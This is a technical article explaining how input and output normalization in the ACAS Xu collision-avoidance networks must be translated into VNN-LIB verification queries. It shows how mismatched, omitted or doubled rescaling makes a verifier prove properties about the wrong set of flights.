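# Input normalization mismatches in neural network verification properties

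## ACAS Xu, input normalization and what a verifier proves

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype neural networks are among the most common test cases for verification programs. Property 1 of the ACAS Xu benchmark applies when another aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the file that a verification program receives requires the network's first input to be at least 0.6. The two conditions agree because software converts the distance before it reaches the network. It subtracts 19,791.091 from the distance in feet and divides the result by 60,261, which turns 55,947.691 feet into 0.6.

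This kind of rescaling is called input normalization, and nearly every neural network uses it. Users of a network can mostly ignore it, but anyone proving something about the network must convert safety requirements from feet and radians into the rescaled numbers that the proof concerns. An input normalization mismatch occurs when this conversion uses different constants from the running system, omits the rescaling or applies it twice. The proof may then be valid but cover a different set of flights from the one intended.

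### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier takes a trained network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to determine whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

In practice, verifiers check the negation of a property by searching the region for an input that violates the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier of the same name and ran it on the ACAS Xu networks. A result of UNSAT (for "unsatisfiable") means that no such input exists, so the property holds. SAT means that the verifier found one, which it returns as a counterexample.

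The region contains infinitely many points, so the tool can't test each one. It relies instead on the network's hidden units, which are all rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, so it has two states: it either passes z on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether any point in the region violates the property. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, so that it can leave most states undecided during the search and split into two cases only where necessary. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the states of all the others.

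Testing gives a weaker kind of assurance. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a neural network: the network is a continuous function, and a faulty advisory can sit between the simulated points. An UNSAT verdict covers the points in between as well. (There is a numerical caveat. Reluplex computes in floating-point arithmetic, and its safeguards against rounding error raise confidence in a verdict without guaranteeing it.)

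Sometimes a verifier can't determine whether a property holds. Many tools compute a set that contains every reachable output but may also include unreachable ones. If that set overlaps the forbidden outputs, the tool can't tell whether the violation is real. NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a MATLAB verification toolbox, lists this outcome as "unknown", alongside "safe" and "unsafe". A verifier can also run out of time, which is no evidence for or against the property. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, shows the verifier Marabou timing out on property 1 for one network with a ten-minute limit, while another verifier, nnenum, proved it.

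### The ACAS Xu networks and their properties

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems, and issues horizontal turning advisories. Its developers originally stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

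Each network covers one combination of two quantities: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) and the previous advisory (five values). That leaves five inputs per network:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
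- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- v_own, the speed of the ownship, in feet per second
- v_int, the speed of the intruder, in feet per second

Both angles are measured counterclockwise. The network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and it produces five scores, one for each advisory: clear-of-conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3.0. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, which is the reverse of the usual convention for classifiers. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes the system as active up to 60,760 feet of separation and recommending clear-of-conflict beyond that.

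Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks, all in physical units, and later work has continued to use them. Two of them show most of what can happen when a property is converted to normalized units.

Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. It requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1500 when ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second and v_int ≤ 60 feet per second. It puts no condition on the two angles, so it must hold for an intruder in any direction and on any heading.

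Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. It states that clear-of-conflict does not have the lowest score when 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees to either side), ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (nearly head-on), v_own ≥ 980 feet per second and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second. For these inputs, the network's advisory must not be to continue towards a collision.

The other eight properties are similar. Property 2 covers the same input region as property 1 and requires that clear-of-conflict not have the highest score. Property 4 is a variant of property 3 in which the intruder is flying away from a faster ownship. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. For instance, property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder 250 to 400 feet away approaches from the left, and property 7 rules out strong turns over the whole input range when the vertical separation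 is large.

Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 networks in roughly 110 hours of computation and timed out on the other four. The tools have since improved, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the company behind MATLAB, reports a proof for all 45.

A verdict applies only to the property as written, and the published results show why that matters even before any rescaling. Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, a network may advise a turn again even when the intruder is far away. They also proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tested. MathWorks, following the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP, tested all 45 and found violations only in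 the three that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those three networks handle encounters in which the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so clear-of-conflict may well be the sensible answer. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and the same discrepancy had appeared in simulations. People could judge these verdicts because they could read the input regions in feet and seconds.

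### From physical inputs to network inputs

Distances in this system run to tens of thousands, while angles never exceed about 3.15. If the first layer gave all five inputs weights of similar size, the distance would outweigh the angles, and training would have to find weights of very different magnitudes to compensate. CAISAR's documentation warns that the bounds in its ACAS Xu files differ from the published ones because training on such wide ranges leads to instability. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) note in *Vehicle* that neural networks in general perform best on normalized data.

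The ACAS Xu networks use the most common recipe. For each input, the software subtracts a constant called the mean and divides by a constant called the range:

network input = (physical input − mean) / range

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the input constants and the permitted values before and after rescaling. The output constants below come from the code in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which gives them to more digits (7.5188840201005975 and 373.94992).

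| Quantity | Unit | Permitted values | Mean | Range | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | feet | 0 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| Angle θ | radians | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading ψ | radians | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Ownship speed v_own | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed v_int | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
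| All five scores | none | – | 7.5189 | 373.95 | – |

For four of the inputs, the mean is the midpoint of the permitted values and the range is their width, so the rescaled values run from −0.5 to 0.5. For the distance, the mean is well below the midpoint of 30,380 feet, and the range of 60,261 feet is 499 feet less than the actual width. Someone who reconstructs the constants from the permitted values will therefore get those four inputs right but the distance wrong.

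The complete path from sensors to advisory has these stages:

physical input → normalization map → network → output rescaling → scores

The physical input is a vector of five numbers in feet, radians and feet per second. The normalization map applies the formula above to each number to produce the network input, which the network turns into five raw outputs. The output rescaling then multiplies each raw output by 373.95 and adds 7.5189, which undoes a normalization that the developers applied to the scores for training.

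The last stage does not affect which advisory is chosen. All five outputs share the same two constants and the multiplier is positive, so the lowest raw output is also the lowest score. Property 3 only compares scores with each other, so its output condition needs no translation. Property 1 compares a score with the fixed number 1500, which the translator has to convert to about 3.9911 on the scale of the raw outputs. Other conventions can also change the output condition. MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score determines the advisory, as MATLAB's functions require, so its version of property 1 requires a score of at least −1500.

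### What the query file contains

Most verifiers read properties in a standard text format called VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard specifies the network in ONNX, a widely used model format, and the property as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, written in the syntax of SMT-LIB, an older language for logical formulas. VNN-COMP adopted a preliminary version of the format, and version 1.0 is now in wide use.

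With the bounds that CAISAR uses for property 1, shortened to ten decimals, a VNN-LIB 1.0 query looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const X_4 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6798577687))
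(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))

(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911256459))
```

The variables X_0 to X_4 are the five network inputs in the order of the table, and Y_0 is the raw output for clear-of-conflict. The last line describes a violation, since the verifier searches for values that satisfy every assertion. If it finds none, property 1 holds. The query also includes upper and lower limits that were implicit in the physical statement. The bound 0.6798577687 corresponds to the maximum distance of 60,760 feet, and each pair of bounds −0.5 and 0.5 spans a full circle.

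None of this is visible in the assertions themselves, which contain only bare numbers. Version 1.0 has no construct for declaring that X_0 is a distance, that the distance was once in feet, or that someone subtracted 19,791.091 from it. An author can put this information in a comment, but comments play no part in the proof. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which presents the design of the format's successor, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) criticize version 1.0 for lacking a formal syntax, a type system and a precise semantics, and for being able to express too little. Those criticisms concern whether a query has one definite mathematical meaning, but a query with a definite meaning can still be about the wrong distances.

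The network file doesn't reliably show whether inputs should be normalized either, because there are two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. MathWorks says the competition's networks need rescaled inputs and outputs, whereas the copies in its own example take feet, radians and feet per second directly. Both versions have the same architecture, with five inputs and five outputs. An X_0 of 0.6 means a distance of more than ten miles in the competition's version but about seven inches in the other.

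Daggitt and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap, meaning the lack of a practical method for connecting a proof about a network with a proof about the system around it. They split the safety argument into three parts. The first shows that the system is safe if its neural component, including the rescaling before and after it, meets some requirement in physical terms. The second shows that the network by itself meets some requirement on its raw inputs and outputs, which verifiers are good at. The third shows that the raw requirement implies the physical one. Verifiers generally can't do this third part, because the conversion may involve discrete data and arbitrary computation. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof step by step, are also a poor fit, because the user would have to write out and reason about the raw requirement by hand. According to Daggitt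 and colleagues, the default is to write the specification separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree. A careful reader can check that judgement with a calculator for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and a public table of constants, but the raw requirement for an image classifier may have tens of thousands of inputs, one or more for every pixel.

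## Translating a physical threshold into a network input exactly

For ACAS Xu, the check with a calculator compares two sets of network inputs. Let P be the set of physical inputs that a requirement covers, and let e be the deployed map, which is the normalization used both in training and in the running system. Applying e to every point of P gives the first set, e(P). The second set is the region R that the verifier works on, which somebody typed into the query file or generated with a script. The translation is exact on the input side when R equals e(P).

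That equality combines two conditions, and they protect different verdicts:

- If R contains all of e(P), a proof carries over to P. For any physical input x in P, the network receives e(x), which lies in R, so the UNSAT result covers it.
- If a counterexample lies in e(P), it is real, because some physical input in P produces it. When R has no points outside e(P), this is true of every counterexample the verifier can return.

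Katz and colleagues define property 6 of the ACAS Xu benchmark as requiring the network to advise clear-of-conflict when an intruder on a nearly opposite heading is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and at least 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) to the left or right. The angle condition covers two separate ranges, so R needs two boxes, one with X_1 between −0.5 and −0.1114 and the other with X_1 between 0.1114 and 0.5. Merging them into a single box from −0.5 to 0.5 would save a query, and a proof for the merged box would still establish property 6 because the box contains e(P). However, the merged box also includes intruders straight ahead, where a turn may well be the right advice, so a counterexample from that region would not be evidence against property 6.

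The opposite mistake is easy to make with the distance condition. Its upper end of 62,000 feet normalizes to 0.7004, whereas the largest permitted distance, 60,760 feet, normalizes to 0.6799. An author who stops at the usual 0.6799 leaves the last 1,240 feet of the published property unproved. This is probably harmless because those distances are outside the system's permitted range, but the author should then shorten P explicitly rather than just let R come out smaller.

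Output constraints must also be translated. If u is the output rescaling and Y is the set of acceptable scores, the verifier must use Y′, the set of raw outputs that u maps into Y.

### The lemma behind the translation

Daggitt and colleagues write the link between the physical requirement and the raw one as the second of three lemmas:

∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

Here Φ is the physical requirement, Ξ is the requirement on raw inputs and outputs, and u ∘ g ∘ e is the complete computation: normalize the input, run the network g, rescale the output. (A related paper, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), numbers the same step Lemma 3.)

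The lemma quantifies over every possible network g, so it is a statement about the translation alone. Suppose Ξ requires g(z) to be in Y′ for every z in R, and Φ requires the score to be in Y for every x in P. If the output side is translated correctly and R contains e(P), the lemma is true by the argument above. If R does not contain e(P), the lemma is false, because some x in P has e(x) outside R, and a network can meet the requirement everywhere on R but produce a forbidden output at e(x). That network satisfies Ξ and violates Φ. No fact about the trained weights can make the lemma true when the containment fails. The lemma still holds after retraining if the normalization constants stay the same, so only the proof about the network itself has to be redone.

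The lemma is a one-way implication, so it doesn't guarantee that a counterexample found in R violates the physical specification. It would hold even if R were the entire input space, although hardly any useful network would then pass. Vehicle, the specification compiler that Daggitt and colleagues built, aims for an implication in both directions. Its queries have a solution exactly when the network violates the physical specification, and it converts any solution back into physical quantities for the user.

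### Bounds on a single input

Most translation work consists of converting upper and lower bounds. For one input with mean m and a positive range r, write z = (x − m) / r for the network input. Then

a ≤ x ≤ b  if and only if  (a − m) / r ≤ z ≤ (b − m) / r

Subtracting m from all three terms and then dividing them by a positive number preserves their order. Both steps are reversible, which proves the "if and only if" and therefore both conditions on R. The steps also preserve strict inequalities and equalities. For example, property 4 requires ψ = 0, which becomes X_2 = 0.

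Because each input is normalized with its own mean and range, a box of physical inputs becomes a box of network inputs, and the bounds can be converted one coordinate at a time. This doesn't work if the preprocessing mixes inputs, as a rotation onto principal components does. The transformed box is then tilted, and any axis-aligned box containing it includes points that no input in the original box produces.

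A negative range reverses the order, so the two ends must swap:

a ≤ x ≤ b  if and only if  (b − m) / r ≤ z ≤ (a − m) / r

None of the ACAS Xu inputs has a negative range, but a change of sign convention has the same effect. Suppose a network expected the angle θ clockwise, while the properties measure it counterclockwise. The effective range would be −2π, and property 5's condition 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 would become −0.0637 ≤ X_1 ≤ −0.0318. An author who converted each bound without reversing the inequalities would write X_1 ≥ −0.0318 and X_1 ≤ −0.0637. No number satisfies both, so the verifier would find no violation and the property would appear to hold.

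This reversal occurs in practice on the output side, where MathWorks flips the sign of the scores and so has to exchange "minimum" and "maximum" in properties 2 to 10.

### Relations between inputs

None of the ten properties compares one input with another. Property 4 describes an intruder slower than the ownship, but it limits each speed separately, to at least 1,000 feet per second for the ownship and 700 to 800 for the intruder. A more general version would need the condition v_own ≥ v_int, which can't be translated by converting bounds one at a time.

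The method that does work is to solve the normalization formula for the physical quantity, x = r·z + m, and substitute. The ownship's speed is 1100·X_3 + 650 and the intruder's is 1200·X_4 + 600, so the condition becomes

1100·X_3 + 650 ≥ 1200·X_4 + 600

or, after simplifying, 22·X_3 − 24·X_4 ≥ −1.

The shortcut X_3 ≥ X_4 is wrong because it excludes encounters that belong to P. For example, when the ownship flies at 650 feet per second and the intruder at 640, X_3 is 0 and X_4 is about 0.033. The shortcut requires the ownship to be faster by a margin that shrinks from 100 feet per second for a stationary intruder to zero for one at 1,200. A proof that used it would not cover any encounter inside that margin.

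The same substitution handles any linear condition. If P requires a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, the network version is

a₁r₁z₁ + … + aₙrₙzₙ ≤ c − (a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ)

The substitution also handles negative ranges, since the minus sign ends up in the coefficient. The author can't avoid it by declaring a variable for the speed in feet per second, because VNN-LIB permits only a fixed set of variables, which represent the network's inputs and outputs (*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, 2024).

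A small published example has a relation between two inputs and an output. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, a seminar talk, consider a car that has to stay on a road in a crosswind. The network receives the current position reading x and the previous reading x′, and it returns a change in velocity y. The safety proof for the car needs −1.25 < y + 2x − x′ < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre line. The normalization map adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, so the bounds ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8·x0 − 4 and x′ = 8·x1 − 4, and writing y0 for the output, turns the safety condition into

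2.75 < 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 < 5.25

A violation can occur at either end, so the compiler produces two queries, one for a value of at most 2.75 and one for a value of at least 5.25. The arithmetic is simple, but a road engineer would not recognize the result, because the coefficients 2 and −1 have become 16 and −8 and the limits are no longer symmetric.

### Property 1 in full

Property 1 needs three conversions on the input side and one on the output side:

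| Physical condition | Calculation | Condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| ρ ≥ 55,947.691 | (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | X_0 ≥ 0.6 |
| v_own ≥ 1,145 | (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 | X_3 ≥ 0.45 |
| v_int ≤ 60 | (60 − 600) / 1,200 | X_4 ≤ −0.45 |
| clear-of-conflict score ≤ 1500 | (1500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 | Y_0 ≤ 3.9911 |

The opposite ends of these intervals, and the bounds on the two angles, come from the permitted values.

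The output condition is violated when Y_0 > 3.9911, but the query file in the previous section asserts Y_0 ≥ 3.9911. A score of exactly 1500 would therefore count as a counterexample even though the property allows it. A proof would still cover everything the property requires.

All three input bounds normalize to round numbers, which is odd for a threshold like 55,947.691 feet. That threshold is exactly 19,791.091 + 0.6 × 60,261. Nobody choosing a distance for operational reasons would specify it to a thousandth of a foot, so Katz and colleagues probably chose 0.6 in network units and converted it to feet. The speeds fit the same explanation, since 1,145 and 60 normalize to 0.45 and −0.45. This is an inference, because they do not explain how they arrived at the threshold.

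If the inference is right, the awkward decimals can be used to check the normalization constants. The constants in the table turn 55,947.691 into exactly 0.6, and a different mean or range would almost certainly leave extra decimal places. The inference also implies that there may be no operational reason for the precise distance. The published requirement is still in feet, so if somebody retrained the networks with a different range, the 55,947.691 feet would stay and the 0.6 would have to change.

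### Property 3 and the published conversions

The distances and angles in property 3 look as if someone chose them in physical units, and their network versions are long decimals. CAISAR's manual lists the converted bounds, so it is possible to compare them with a calculation from the constants:

| Physical bound | Calculation | CAISAR's value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ ≥ 1,500 | (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | −0.3035311561 |
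| ρ ≤ 1,800 | (1,800 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | −0.2985528119 |
| θ between −0.06 and 0.06 | ±0.06 / 2π | ±0.0095492966 |
| ψ ≥ 3.10 | 3.10 / 2π | 0.4933803236 |
| v_own ≥ 980 | (980 − 650) / 1,100 | 0.3 |
| v_int ≥ 960 | (960 − 600) / 1,200 | 0.3 |

The calculation reproduces every value to the ten decimals shown. Both speed thresholds become 0.3, so they may also have been originally chosen in network units. As with property 1, the upper bounds that the property doesn't state come from the inputs' permitted ranges, which end at 0.5 in network units for ψ, v_own and v_int.

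By its own account, CAISAR adapted its numbers from a repository of converted properties, so a source that starts from the physical bounds is a helpful check. DNNV, another framework that passes properties to several verifiers, does the conversion in code in the *Examples* part of its documentation. The code lists the lower bounds, upper bounds, means and ranges as separate arrays, subtracts the means from the bounds, divides by the ranges, and uses the result as the input region for property 3. The constants and formula match the table, so the regions agree, apart from a difference of less than one part in a million because DNNV rounds π. DNNV's version is also easier to check because the file still shows the values in feet and radians.

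For the output condition, the violation is that clear-of-conflict has the lowest score, or ties for it. In a query this takes four assertions:

```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

There is no constant in them to convert.

An exact conversion does not help if the physical bounds are wrong, and the formula gives no sign that they are. For property 4, the table in MathWorks' worked example gives the intruder's speed as 0 to 400 feet per second, while Katz and colleagues give 700 to 800. The first interval becomes −0.5 to −0.1667 and the second 0.0833 to 0.1667, so the two versions of the property have no encounters in common. MathWorks' code loads its bounds from a separate file, so the discrepancy may be confined to the table.

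### Output conditions that survive a neglected rescaling

The output rescaling doesn't change which ACAS Xu advisory has the lowest score, and a short proof extends this to every comparison between scores. Suppose every score is r·Y + m, with the same mean m and the same positive range r for all outputs. Then for any two outputs i and j,

score_i − score_j = (r·Y_i + m) − (r·Y_j + m) = r·(Y_i − Y_j)

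Since r is positive, the scores have the same order as the raw outputs, including any ties. One score being lower than another is therefore equivalent to its raw output being lower. Any condition built by combining such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not" has the same truth value before and after the rescaling. Examples are "lowest", "not highest" and "one of these two is lowest". An author who forgets the output rescaling will still get these conditions right.

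Absolute thresholds don't have this protection. The condition score ≤ c is equivalent to Y ≤ (c − m) / r, so leaving c unconverted gives the same condition only if c = (c − m) / r. For the ACAS Xu constants, that means c is about −0.02. A required margin must still be divided by the range, but the mean cancels, so "lower by at least 10 points" becomes "lower by at least 10 / 373.95", or about 0.027.

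Sorting the ten properties by their output conditions leaves only one that needs the constants:

| Property | Condition on the scores | Violation in raw outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear-of-conflict is at most 1500 | Y_0 is above 3.9911 |
| 2 | clear-of-conflict is not the highest | Y_0 is the highest |
| 3 and 4 | clear-of-conflict is not the lowest | Y_0 is the lowest |
| 5 | strong right is the lowest | some output is below Y_4 |
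| 6 and 10 | clear-of-conflict is the lowest | some output is below Y_0 |
| 7 | neither strong turn is the lowest | Y_3 or Y_4 is the lowest |
| 8 | clear-of-conflict or weak left is the lowest | some output is below both Y_0 and Y_1 |
| 9 | strong left is the lowest | some output is below Y_3 |

CAISAR relies on this in a specification file that states all ten properties in physical units. The file applies the output constants in property 1 and compares raw outputs in the other nine. This shortcut is sound, but it makes the benchmark less useful for testing translation tools. Those nine properties would have the same verdicts with any output mean and any positive range, so only property 1 can expose an error in the output constants. All ten still depend on the input constants.

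The proof requires the outputs to share a mean and a range, and in many networks they share neither. When a network predicts several physical quantities, developers often normalize each one with its own statistics. For example, a network might predict how far apart two aircraft will pass after a left turn and after a right turn. If the left output has a mean of 2,000 feet and a range of 1,000, and the right output has a mean of 5,000 and a range of 4,000, then raw outputs of 0.5 for left and 0 for right stand for 2,500 and 5,000 feet. The left turn has the higher raw output even though the right turn leaves twice the separation.

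Equal ranges alone would not correct the order. With a range of 1,000 for both outputs and the same two means, the values would again be 2,500 and 5,000 feet. For such a network, the property "the right turn leaves at least as much separation as the left" needs the same substitution as a relation between inputs. With the original ranges, it becomes 4000·Y_right + 5000 ≥ 1000·Y_left + 2000.

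## How a wrong or missing normalization changes the property checked

The conversions above use the deployed system's constants. An author who uses different constants still gets a well-formed query, and the verifier may well answer it correctly, but the answer applies to different physical inputs. A short calculation shows which ones.

### The region actually checked

Take one input with deployed mean m and range r, and suppose the author of a property assumed a mean m′ and a range r′. The author turns a threshold t into

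z = (t − m′) / r′

and writes z into the query. In the running system, the network receives z when the physical input x satisfies (x − m) / r = z, which means x = m + r·z. Substituting the author's z gives the threshold that the verifier really checks:

checked threshold = m + (r / r′)(t − m′)

With the right constants, this equals t. If the ratio k = r / r′ is 1 and only the means differ, every threshold moves by m − m′. CAISAR has a small error of this kind in the file that states all ten ACAS Xu properties in physical units. The file uses a distance mean of 19,791.0 instead of 19,791.091, so all distance thresholds move outwards by 0.091 feet, or about an inch. Property 1's threshold therefore normalizes to 0.6000015 instead of 0.6. A proof from this file does not cover intruders between 55,947.691 and 55,947.782 feet away, but this gap is too small to matter in flight.

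If k is not 1, exactly one threshold still comes out right:

p = (m − k·m′) / (1 − k)

For every other threshold t, the formula gives p + k(t − p), which multiplies the distance from p by k. When the means agree, p is the mean, so an author who tests a conversion only near the mean will see almost no error, even if the range is badly wrong.

The same formula applies to counterexamples. A tool that reports them in physical units has to convert them back with the author's constants, so a reported value t corresponds to the physical value m + (r / r′)(t − m′).

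### What the error does to a verdict

Let P be the set of physical inputs that the requirement covers and C the region actually checked. How an error affects the verdict depends on how the two sets overlap:

| How C compares with P | If the verifier returns UNSAT | If it returns a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| C contains P and other inputs | The proof covers all of P | It may be spurious (outside P) |
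| C is only part of P | False assurance: the rest of P is unchecked | It is real |
| C and P overlap, and each has inputs outside the other | False assurance for part of P | It may be spurious |
| C and P have no inputs in common | No evidence about P | It is spurious |
| C is empty | Vacuous: every network passes | Cannot happen |

If p lies inside a single band from a to b, a k below 1 shrinks the band and gives false assurance, while a k above 1 stretches it, which keeps proofs valid but allows spurious counterexamples. If p lies outside the band, the whole band moves towards or away from p, causing both false assurance and spurious counterexamples.

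Narrow bands far from p are the most likely to be shifted so far that the checked band no longer overlaps the intended one. For example, property 1 requires an ownship speed between 1,145 and 1,200 feet per second, and the deployed mean is 650. The ends of this band are 495 and 550 above the mean, so the two bands don't overlap if k is below 495/550 = 0.9, which happens if the assumed range is 1,225 instead of 1,100.

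When a network has several inputs, normalizing just one of them incorrectly can invalidate the verdict. If the checked and intended ranges for the ownship's speed don't overlap, then C and P have no encounters in common, however accurate the other four conversions are.

Output bounds follow the same formula with the output constants, but widening them makes a property easier to prove, whereas widening the input bounds makes it harder. If the verifier checks "score at most 1500" with a threshold above 1500, a proof gives false assurance. If the threshold is below 1500, some counterexamples will be spurious.

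### Mixing up the two versions of the ACAS Xu networks

Downloading the wrong copy of the network can produce the results in the bottom rows of that table, even if every constant is correct. One published version takes physical units and the other needs rescaled inputs, and the file names don't distinguish them. The physical-unit copies, which MathWorks takes from the repository of Katz and colleagues, have names such as ACASXU_run2a_1_1_batch_2000.onnx. NNV's tutorial loads a file with exactly that name alongside a VNN-LIB property file. If the property file contains the usual converted bounds, it needs the rescaled version of the network.

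The table applies the formula to property 3 for both ways of mixing up the versions. Omitting the normalization corresponds to m′ = 0 and r′ = 1. Sending converted bounds to a network that takes physical units corresponds to m = 0 and r = 1.

| Input | Intended | Physical bounds, rescaled network | Converted bounds, physical-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 90.4 million to 108.5 million | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
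| Angle θ (rad) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.377 to 0.377 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading ψ (rad) | 3.10 to π | 19.48 to 19.74 | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 980 to 1,200 | 1.08 million to 1.32 million | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 960 to 1,200 | 1.15 million to 1.44 million | 0.3 to 0.5 |

In the third column, an intruder that should be 1,500 feet away is about 17,000 miles away. The verifier's result then depends on how the author wrote the upper limits. If they came from a template for the rescaled network, the query contains both X_0 ≥ 1500 and X_0 ≤ 0.6799. No number satisfies both, so the verifier reports that property 3 holds for every network. If the upper limits are also in physical units, the region isn't empty, and a ReLU network still computes scores for inputs in it. The verifier may then return either a proof or a counterexample, but neither shows whether the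 network satisfies property 3.

In the last column, the distance to the intruder is negative. The verifier reports no error, because it processes −0.3035 like any other number. The heading error is less obvious. The value 0.4934 radians is about 28 degrees, so the nearly head-on intruder is now flying in roughly the same direction as the ownship.

These regions are clearly absurd when converted back to feet. An omission that affects only an angle is harder to spot, because angles in radians and rescaled angles are numbers of similar size. Property 5 concerns an intruder at 0.2 to 0.4 radians, or about 11 to 23 degrees to the left. If the author converts everything except this condition, the query has X_1 between 0.2 and 0.4, which is within the permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. The physical angle is then 1.26 to 2.51 radians, or 72 to 144 degrees, so the query covers ordinary encounters with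 an aircraft beside or behind the ownship, none of which belong to property 5.

Running a property on the other version of the network is straightforward if the author converts both the input and output bounds. The usual conversion takes physical units to rescaled values, and r·z + m reverses it, so X_0 ≥ 0.6 becomes X_0 ≥ 55,947.691 feet and Y_0 ≥ 3.9911 becomes a score of at least 1500. Alternatively, the author can leave the property unchanged and build the conversion into the network. MathWorks restated all ten competition properties in physical units and ran them on its unscaled networks. Of 186 combinations of a property and a network, it proved 137, found violations in 47 and timed out on two.

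### Applying the normalization twice

Someone who copies 0.6 from a VNN-LIB file into a script that normalizes bounds will normalize it twice. DNNV's example code takes bounds in feet and converts them itself, so this mistake would be easy to make there.

The query then contains (0.6 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.32841, which corresponds to a distance of 0.6 feet under the deployed map. In general, inverting the deployed map undoes the second normalization, so the region actually checked consists of the once-normalized numbers read as physical quantities. Property 1's distance band of 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet shrinks to 0.6 to 0.68 feet, or about seven to eight inches. In this region, the ownship's speed is half a foot per second and the intruder's speed is negative.

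Sending property 1's converted bounds to a physical-unit network gives this same physical region. That network normalizes its inputs, so the bounds are again normalized twice.

A doubled normalization is hard to notice. The distance stays within the permitted values, since −0.32841 is just above the minimum of −0.32842, and the intruder's speed falls below its lower limit of −0.5 by less than 0.001. Only the ownship's speed is clearly out of range, at about −0.59. The region is also much smaller than the intended one, so the verifier will probably finish sooner. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for its proofs of property 1, so a result within seconds from a similar tool would be a reason to recheck the bounds, though users could easily mistake it for good news.

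### An output bound left unconverted

Property 1 requires a clear-of-conflict score of at most 1500. If the author converts the inputs but leaves this bound alone, the query asks whether the raw output can exceed 1500. A raw output of 1500 stands for a score of

373.94992 × 1500 + 7.51888 ≈ 560,932

so the verifier checks a limit 374 times as high as the intended one.

For the published networks, the property becomes vacuous. MathWorks proved the correct version for all 45, so the raw output never exceeds 3.9911 in this region. That is far below the bound of 1500, and the verifier should therefore return UNSAT every time. All 45 verdicts would also be right for the intended property, but only because the networks satisfy its stricter bound, which the query didn't check.

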